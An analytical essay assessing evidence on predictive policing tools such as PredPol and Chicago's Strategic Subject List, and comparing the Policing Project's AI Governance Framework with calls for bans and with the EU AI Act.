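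On days when officers used the software's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the flagged squares was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, this came to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4% below the 58 the researchers estimated for a week without such patrols. The estimate for the analysts' maps was about half as large and not statistically significant.

The 7.4% reduction is relative to no directed patrol, so it does not show that the software beat the analysts. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of programme ratings, rates the programme "Promising" but wrongly describes the figure as a reduction compared with analyst-directed patrols. Mohler and colleagues did not test the difference between the software and the analysts. In their published figures, it is only about 0.8 of its standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

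The 7.4% figure also has a problem, because the random draw determined which map officers had but not how long they spent in the flagged squares. They went there when they had time, so on a day with many burglaries they would be busy answering calls and patrol the squares less. High crime would then go with low patrol time even if the patrols deterred nobody. The draw does allow a direct comparison of total crime between days with the analyst's map and days with the software's. The Foothill division had 62 days of each, with 347 crimes on the analyst's days and 346 on the software's. The trial didn't demonstrate a benefit, though a trial of this size could have missed a modest one.

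Mohler and his co-author Jeffrey Brantingham had founded PredPol, and three other authors were on its board of advisers. They disclosed this, and the random draw limits how much anyone's hopes could affect the result. But a department that wanted independent evidence of deterrence would have needed another source.

### PredPol: efficiency, investigations and precision

The software saved time for some analysts, including those in Los Angeles, who had each spent 1.5 to 2 hours a day on the maps. The evidence on enforcement, which the Policing Project asks about, is thin. The Markup compared forecasts with arrests in 11 departments and found no strong relationship. The company had argued that patrols based on its forecasts would deter crime and reduce arrests, but arrest rates did not fall.

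There is even less evidence about investigative benefits. PredPol forecast where crime was likely but did not identify suspects, and the Los Angeles trial did not measure whether the tool helped detectives.

PredPol's best results were on precision. Mohler and colleagues also compared the software's maps with analysts' maps, using ones that officers had not received so that patrols could not affect the result. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the software's squares contained 4.7% of the relevant crimes, against 2.1% for the analyst's and 1.0% for random squares. In Maidstone, England, the figures were 9.8%, 6.8% and 0.1%. The software clearly found a pattern in the records and used it better than the analysts did, although more than 90% of the relevant crimes in each place happened outside its squares.

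The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) independently checked forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, where police bought them but rarely if ever used them to direct patrols. It compared 23,631 forecasts from 2018 with crime reports and found that 0.6% of the robbery and assault forecasts and 0.1% of the burglary forecasts came true. Even a perfect forecaster would have scored little more than 1%, because the software made 80 forecasts a day in a city with about one relevant crime a day. The software predicted 34 of 336 crimes, or 10%, which is the figure closest to the trial's measure. The Markup judged this slightly better than throwing darts at a map. It also quoted a police chief in Elgin, Illinois, who wrote that many officers thought their own experience led them to similar predictions.

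Precision also matters because it is supposed to spare the general public. In an earlier analysis of 5.9 million forecasts for 38 cities and counties, The Markup found that in 32 of them, the most heavily targeted areas had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. The company replied that its software had no demographic data and that people in those areas reported more crime. This defence would be reasonable for burglary, but some departments also used the software for drug offences, against the company's advice. Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 drug-related forecasts, and police there arrested Black residents for cannabis possession at twice the rate of white residents.

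The Markup could not show that the forecasts caused any particular stop or arrest. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined arrests from the Los Angeles trial. According to The Markup's summary, it found about the same overall arrest rate for people of colour under the software's maps as under the analysts'. This suggests that the software did not make matters worse than existing practice, but not that existing practice was fair. The burden of policing on particular streets may have become more constant. In the Southwest division, 62% of the software's squares were still on its map 30 days later, compared with 3% of the analyst's.

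Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in the spring of 2020, after years of local resistance and national criticism, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors and other police technology, hired its engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought the code for Geolitica's prediction model. PredPol's test results are therefore weak evidence about the replacement, which would need its own assessment under the Framework.

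### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's list was a person-based tool that used an algorithm to score people on their risk of being involved in gun violence, as victims or perpetrators. The RAND Corporation, a research organization, evaluated an early version from 2013 by comparing the 426 people on it with similar people who were not. It found no evidence of deterrence or protection, since those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed. But they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

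The extra arrests might count as an investigative benefit if the list had led detectives to the right people, but they might also mean that police looked harder at people whose names they already had. RAND's researchers thought some officers might have used the list as a source of leads after shootings, and found that officers had little guidance on what to do with it. The Framework's first step is to state a tool's purpose and prohibited uses in writing, so a department that wanted to protect likely victims would have had to say whether detectives could also treat them as suspects.

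The *Chicago Sun-Times* obtained a later version of the database in 2017 and reported that 85% of the people with the highest scores were Black men, some of whom had no violent criminal record, according to The Markup. The percentage does not by itself show that the scores were wrong, because Black men also made up a large majority of Chicago's shooting victims, and a person can be at high risk of being shot without having hurt anyone. The list might have been a good way to choose whom to offer help, but using it to decide whom police should watch put many people under suspicion because they were at risk of being shot. Chicago police stopped using the list in November 2019.

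## Why do others want these tools banned, and how does the Policing Project differ?

Six months before Chicago gave up its list, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, questioned the police records behind it and behind similar tools elsewhere. All three worked at the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University that is separate from the Policing Project. They thank Friedman for his feedback, and the Policing Project's *Our Framework*, the earlier full text of its AI Governance Framework, cites their article to explain feedback loops.

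They used "dirty data" to mean records that corrupt, biased or unlawful policing had produced or influenced. The term covers both arrests of innocent people on planted evidence and crime statistics that police altered to look better. In New York, for example, some commanders went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints.

### Thirteen places with a record of misconduct

Richardson and colleagues found 13 places where police had developed or used a predictive system at about the time an official investigation, court order or settlement documented unlawful or biased policing. These included Chicago, New York, New Orleans and Seattle. In nine of the 13, records from the period of misconduct were available to train or inform the system. The evidence from the other four was inconclusive.

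New Orleans is one of the clearer cases. The Justice Department found that police there had made unlawful stops and arrests and used excessive force, mostly against Black residents. Richardson and colleagues date these practices to 2005 through 2011. In 2012 the city began using a Palantir data-mining system under a contract that key officials did not know about. The system drew on police reports, calls for service and the cards officers fill in after questioning people, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had cleaned these records first. According to city documents, the people the system identified as victims or perpetrators of violent crime were overwhelmingly young Black men, the group that police had disproportionately targeted. The researchers acknowledge that this match could have other explanations.

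The researchers present Maricopa County, Arizona, as one of their nine cases, but the evidence there is much weaker. A federal court found that the sheriff's office had unconstitutionally stopped and detained Latino drivers, but the office had no known predictive system of its own. Four cities in the county had used or tested one, and they shared data or officers with the sheriff. The researchers could not establish that any of the sheriff's records had reached the software.

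The study identifies a serious risk but does not measure its effect, because the researchers did not compare forecasts made with and without the tainted records. They also deliberately chose places with documented misconduct, so their count cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is among police forces generally.

Richardson and colleagues' finding about the settlements may be more useful to legislators. Most of the 13 jurisdictions made some reforms to how police collect and review data, but none of the settlements restricted the use of records from the years of misconduct. Richardson and colleagues wanted such restrictions, and they wanted the public to be able to "know, assess, and reject" predictive systems, but they did not call for a general ban. Under the Policing Project's Framework, vendors might have to explain why they chose their training data and how they will remedy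 its bias, but they could still use records from a period of proven misconduct. A legislature could forbid the use of those records without banning forecasts.

### Who wants a ban

Some groups go further than Richardson and her colleagues. While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, a coalition led by European Digital Rights and the criminal justice group Fair Trials campaigned against predictions about both people and places. Griff Ferris of Fair Trials said that "the only way to protect people" was to prohibit such predictions, according to Computer Weekly's *Ban predictive policing systems in EU AI Act, says civil society*.

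In the United States, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) answered the same federal request for comments as the Policing Project did in January 2024. *Overview of EPIC's Comments to DOJ and DHS* (Villegas Bravo, 2024) summarizes its position. EPIC wanted police to stop using face recognition and social media surveillance immediately. It also strongly criticized person-based prediction, which police increasingly use on young people, because it thought the practice would entrench biased policing. But it did not call for an immediate stop to person-based prediction. Instead, it asked the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security to prohibit any surveillance technology until someone had verified that the technology does not discriminate.

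### Can anyone repair police records?

Supporters of a ban start from the claim that police records document enforcement as well as crime. Richardson and colleagues point out that predictive tools have mostly focused on street and property crime, even though they cite estimates that 25% of households have been victims of white-collar crime, compared with about 7% for property crime. These figures come from different surveys and are only roughly comparable.

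A simulation using drug arrests in Oakland, California, illustrates the same problem. Researchers fed the city's arrest records into an algorithm like PredPol's and found that it would have concentrated patrols in mostly Black neighbourhoods, where most past enforcement had taken place. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, describes the simulation in a July 2026 analysis and considers it a reason for audits and transparency, but not for abandoning the technology.

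The Policing Project accepts the claim about police records, and its Framework states that more policing brings more enforcement "and a perception of more crime". Richardson and colleagues doubt that the Project's preference for crimes reported by the public solves the problem, because callers have biases too and officers decide how to classify what callers tell them. Los Angeles police, for example, wrongly recorded 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. But the researchers cite a National Academies report that treats racial bias in calls for service as an open question. Their objection is stronger for complaints about suspicious people than for burglary, because a burglary victim usually has a broken window or a missing television.

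The two sides disagree more sharply about whether vendors can correct the data. According to Richardson and colleagues, police departments have little incentive to find their own bad records, and nobody has a method for spotting misconduct as it happens, so new data may be tainted too. They also see no technical way for vendors to adjust for crimes that police never recorded.

The Policing Project is more hopeful. In the notes to its Framework, it mentions methods for removing bias and feedback loops from predictive algorithms, calls this "a developing field of science", and suggests that lawmakers require "reasonable technical measures given the current state of the art". The Project cites the article for the problem but relies partly on a kind of remedy that the article calls inadequate, and it does not answer the article's reasons.

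The point about missing records is the hardest to answer. Victim surveys can show how many crimes go unreported, but they rarely show on which blocks those crimes happened, and place-based forecasts need that information. The Project could reply, though it does not, that a regulator may refuse a tool when a department can't show that its records are sound. This rule would effectively ban the tools in a city with New Orleans's history, while other cities could still apply for approval.

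### More enforcement against the same people

The European coalition also argued that predictions lead to surveillance, searches, fines and questioning, and that these mainly affect racial minorities. The Star's *Pushback against AI policing in Europe heats up over racism fears* (2021) reports that Damien Sardjoe was 14 when Amsterdam police put him on a list of 600 people they thought likely to commit serious crimes, and that his life then began to deteriorate.

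Florida provides stronger evidence of harm. Beginning in 2011, the Pasco County Sheriff's Office used an algorithm to flag residents, including children, as likely offenders, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes, often at night. Former deputies said that the office's leaders wanted them to pressure people until they moved away or sued. Four residents sued, and in 2024 the office paid them $105,000, acknowledged that it had violated residents' constitutional rights, and agreed never to run such a programme again.

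The R Street Institute blames the way Pasco County's sheriff used the predictions, and contrasts it with focused deterrence, in which police warn the people at highest risk and offer them social services. A review of two dozen evaluations found that most of these programmes clearly reduced violence. This is a good reason not to forbid police from identifying people at risk, but the evidence concerns the warnings and the help, and does not show that software chooses participants better than people do.

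The Policing Project's Framework only partly addresses the objection. The state regulator could immediately suspend any use of a tool that targets people by race, unless race is part of a suspect's description. But the baseline policy for police departments is weaker because it would only bar officers from using race as the "sole factor" for initiating enforcement. EPIC also asked for guidelines on when police may visit or investigate someone based solely on a prediction. The Framework has none, although the regulator could add them to the baseline policy. If a legislature let police agencies choose their own predictive tools, a sheriff like Pasco County's could approve his own programme.

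### Does approval make a bad tool respectable?

Another objection is to regulatory approval itself. Richardson and colleagues write that skewed records create a "questionable data-driven justification" for more policing in places that police already watch closely, and they warn against letting predictive systems replace police reform. They do not apply this argument to approval by a regulator, but it is easy to extend. A police chief could cite a state certificate in response to residents' complaints, even if the regulator had set a low standard.

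The Policing Project warns of a similar danger with community advisory boards, which it says can become a "rubber stamp" for the police, but it says nothing comparable about the regulator. The introduction to the December 2025 draft suggests how it would reply. There, the Policing Project explains that it published early because police are already using AI, "often in the absence of clear rules". The implied argument is that if police will use these tools anyway, refusing to write rules protects nobody. That is a good answer to people who oppose any regulation, but not to people who want a ban, because a ban is also a clear rule.

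The Framework allows for a ban, since a state may prohibit a tool outright and an approving body may find some harms unjustifiable. The Policing Project also asks legislatures to prohibit uses of AI that are "inherently intrusive" and have no legitimate police purpose. Predictive tools would probably not be prohibited under that test, since police can nearly always name a legitimate purpose, such as preventing shootings.

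In practice, the Policing Project differs from EPIC mainly in what a department must prove. EPIC would keep a tool out of use until it had passed tests for bias and disparate impact. On discrimination, the Framework bans only what is *unlawful*. A burglary forecast that sends more patrols to Black neighbourhoods might be lawful, and so pass the Framework's test, but fail EPIC's.

### What lawmakers have banned

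In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol began, became the first US city to ban predictive policing. Oakland and, according to The Star, New Orleans had also banned it by October 2021. The Framework would let cities keep such bans if they are consistent with state law. In 2024, some members of Congress proposed a milder measure, urging the Justice Department to stop funding predictive tools until recipients could show that they would not use them in discriminatory ways.

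A ban needs a good definition because vendors now sell prediction under other names, such as "data fusion" and "real-time intelligence", according to the R Street Institute. A legislature could avoid this problem by borrowing the Framework's definition, which depends on what a tool does, not on what the vendor calls it.

The EU's AI Act prohibits the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to the law firm Holla's guide *The AI Act explained* (2025).

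The word "solely" limits the ban. Timelex, another law firm, explains in *Understanding the impact of the AI act for Law Enforcement* that the ban does not cover a tool that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts. The Act treats such a tool as high-risk, so police may use it under stricter rules. CDT Europe warns in *Privacy and Surveillance* (2024) that exceptions like this "threaten to undermine the rules". The ban also covers only predictions of offending, so a tool that predicted only who was likely to be a victim could remain lawful.

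The EU AI Act's ban does not cover place-based forecasts. Fair Trials' *Partial ban on predictive policing included in final EU AI Act* objects that police forces across Europe use them widely, and that the European Parliament had voted for a significantly stronger ban. The campaign against them has continued, and Statewatch's 2025 report *New Technology, Old Injustice* argues that systems focused on locations lead to racial and socio-economic profiling just as those focused on individuals do.

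The Project has published an overview of the Act and, in its *Governing AI* collection, suggests that the Act could serve as a model for American regulation. But the Framework cites the Act's list of banned practices to support prohibiting AI that infers people's religion or sexual characteristics, and does not cite it for prediction. The Framework is more permissive than the Act about predicting who will offend, because a state could approve such predictions even if they rested on profiling alone. It is stricter about place-based forecasts, which would need approval before any police department could use them.

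### The case for forecasting places

Other critics worry that rules could keep useful tools from the police. Crime is concentrated in a few places, and hot-spot policing, which focuses officers on those places, has some of the strongest evidence in criminology. The R Street Institute calls the best forms of predictive policing a natural extension of this approach. The institute thinks most highly of risk-terrain modelling, which forecasts crime from a place's physical features. In evaluations in several cities, including Chicago, Newark and Glendale, Arizona, crime fell after police or their partners acted on the results. Because the method is open, a city can see why the model marked a block, and might respond by securing a vacant building instead of sending another patrol.

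An open method does not guarantee clean data. Richardson and colleagues report that Chicago, Newark and Glendale all tried risk-terrain software. They found that Chicago's system used arrest records and that Newark's may have used biased ones, but found no evidence that tainted records from the county sheriff entered Glendale's. An open method makes such problems easier to find, but someone still has to check the data.

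The evidence for forecasting software is also much thinner than the evidence for hot-spot policing. A 2024 review of place-based prediction screened 161 studies, and only six met its strictest standard, a randomized field test that accounted for crime moving elsewhere. RAND ran a randomized trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no meaningful drop in property crime. The R Street Institute concedes it is hard to tell what an algorithm adds to "a well-drawn pin map".

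This concession weakens the case against approval rules. A commander can draw a pin map without AI, and the Framework would not require approval for it. If the state rejected a forecasting product, the department could still send officers to places with many burglaries and would lose only what the software added. Pin maps are also a problem for supporters of a ban, since a map based on biased records can send officers to the same streets as the software would.

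The R Street Institute puts predictive policing in its "adopt with caution" category and does not itself complain about approval rules. Before police deploy these tools, it wants independent bias audits, outside oversight and published criteria for flagging people and places. It also thinks taxpayers should not pay for the tools without independent evidence that they work, which is more than the Framework asks for.

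The Policing Project itself says that assessment should not be "so onerous as to be unworkable". A small police department may have no one who can evaluate an algorithm. Under the Framework, small departments would get simple digital forms, sample approvals and guidance on measuring performance. Regional data custodians or private certifiers could help them comply with the data rules.

The waiver for tools that resemble an approved one would save much repeated work, but for predictive tools it could skip the most important check, because the same software may work acceptably with one city's records and badly with another's. A careful regulator would therefore count the quality of local records among the "deployment conditions" that must be similar.

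### Pilots and sandboxes

Some evidence is available only after police have tried a tool. The Policing Project's earlier outline of the Framework recommended monitored pilots for systems whose benefits and risks nobody could yet establish. The fuller text describes a pilot as an agreement among the state regulator, the developer, a police department and a research institution. The researchers study the tool with public funding and the pilot ends with a public report, though the regulator can stop the trial early if serious harm appears. Such a pilot would provide the independent test that the ordinary approval process lacks.

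The programme is meant for technologies that police have not widely deployed and researchers have not widely studied. A new product might qualify, but conventional crime forecasting, sold for more than a decade, might not. A pilot would also expose residents to a tool of unknown value, and people who want a ban would probably object, especially in neighbourhoods that police already watch closely.

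The Framework also proposes a regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops a product under close supervision. The company could get data and technical advice from the regulator and would not pay fines for inadvertent violations. Police could not use the product in any criminal investigation or prosecution while it was in the sandbox. That rule would stop detectives from using an untested score, but it might not stop a department from using an untested forecast to plan patrols, because a patrol is not necessarily an investigation. A legislature could close this gap by forbidding any operational use of products in the sandbox.

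The Policing Project's example of a successful sandbox involved a predictive tool. Thames Valley Police in England worked with the UK's data protection regulator on "Thames Valley Together", a data-sharing service that predicts serious violence and identifies its underlying causes. The police updated their privacy notice, held public meetings and notified people whose data they had obtained. The Project credits this process with improving public safety and civil liberties, but gives no figures on whether the predictions were accurate or violence fell.
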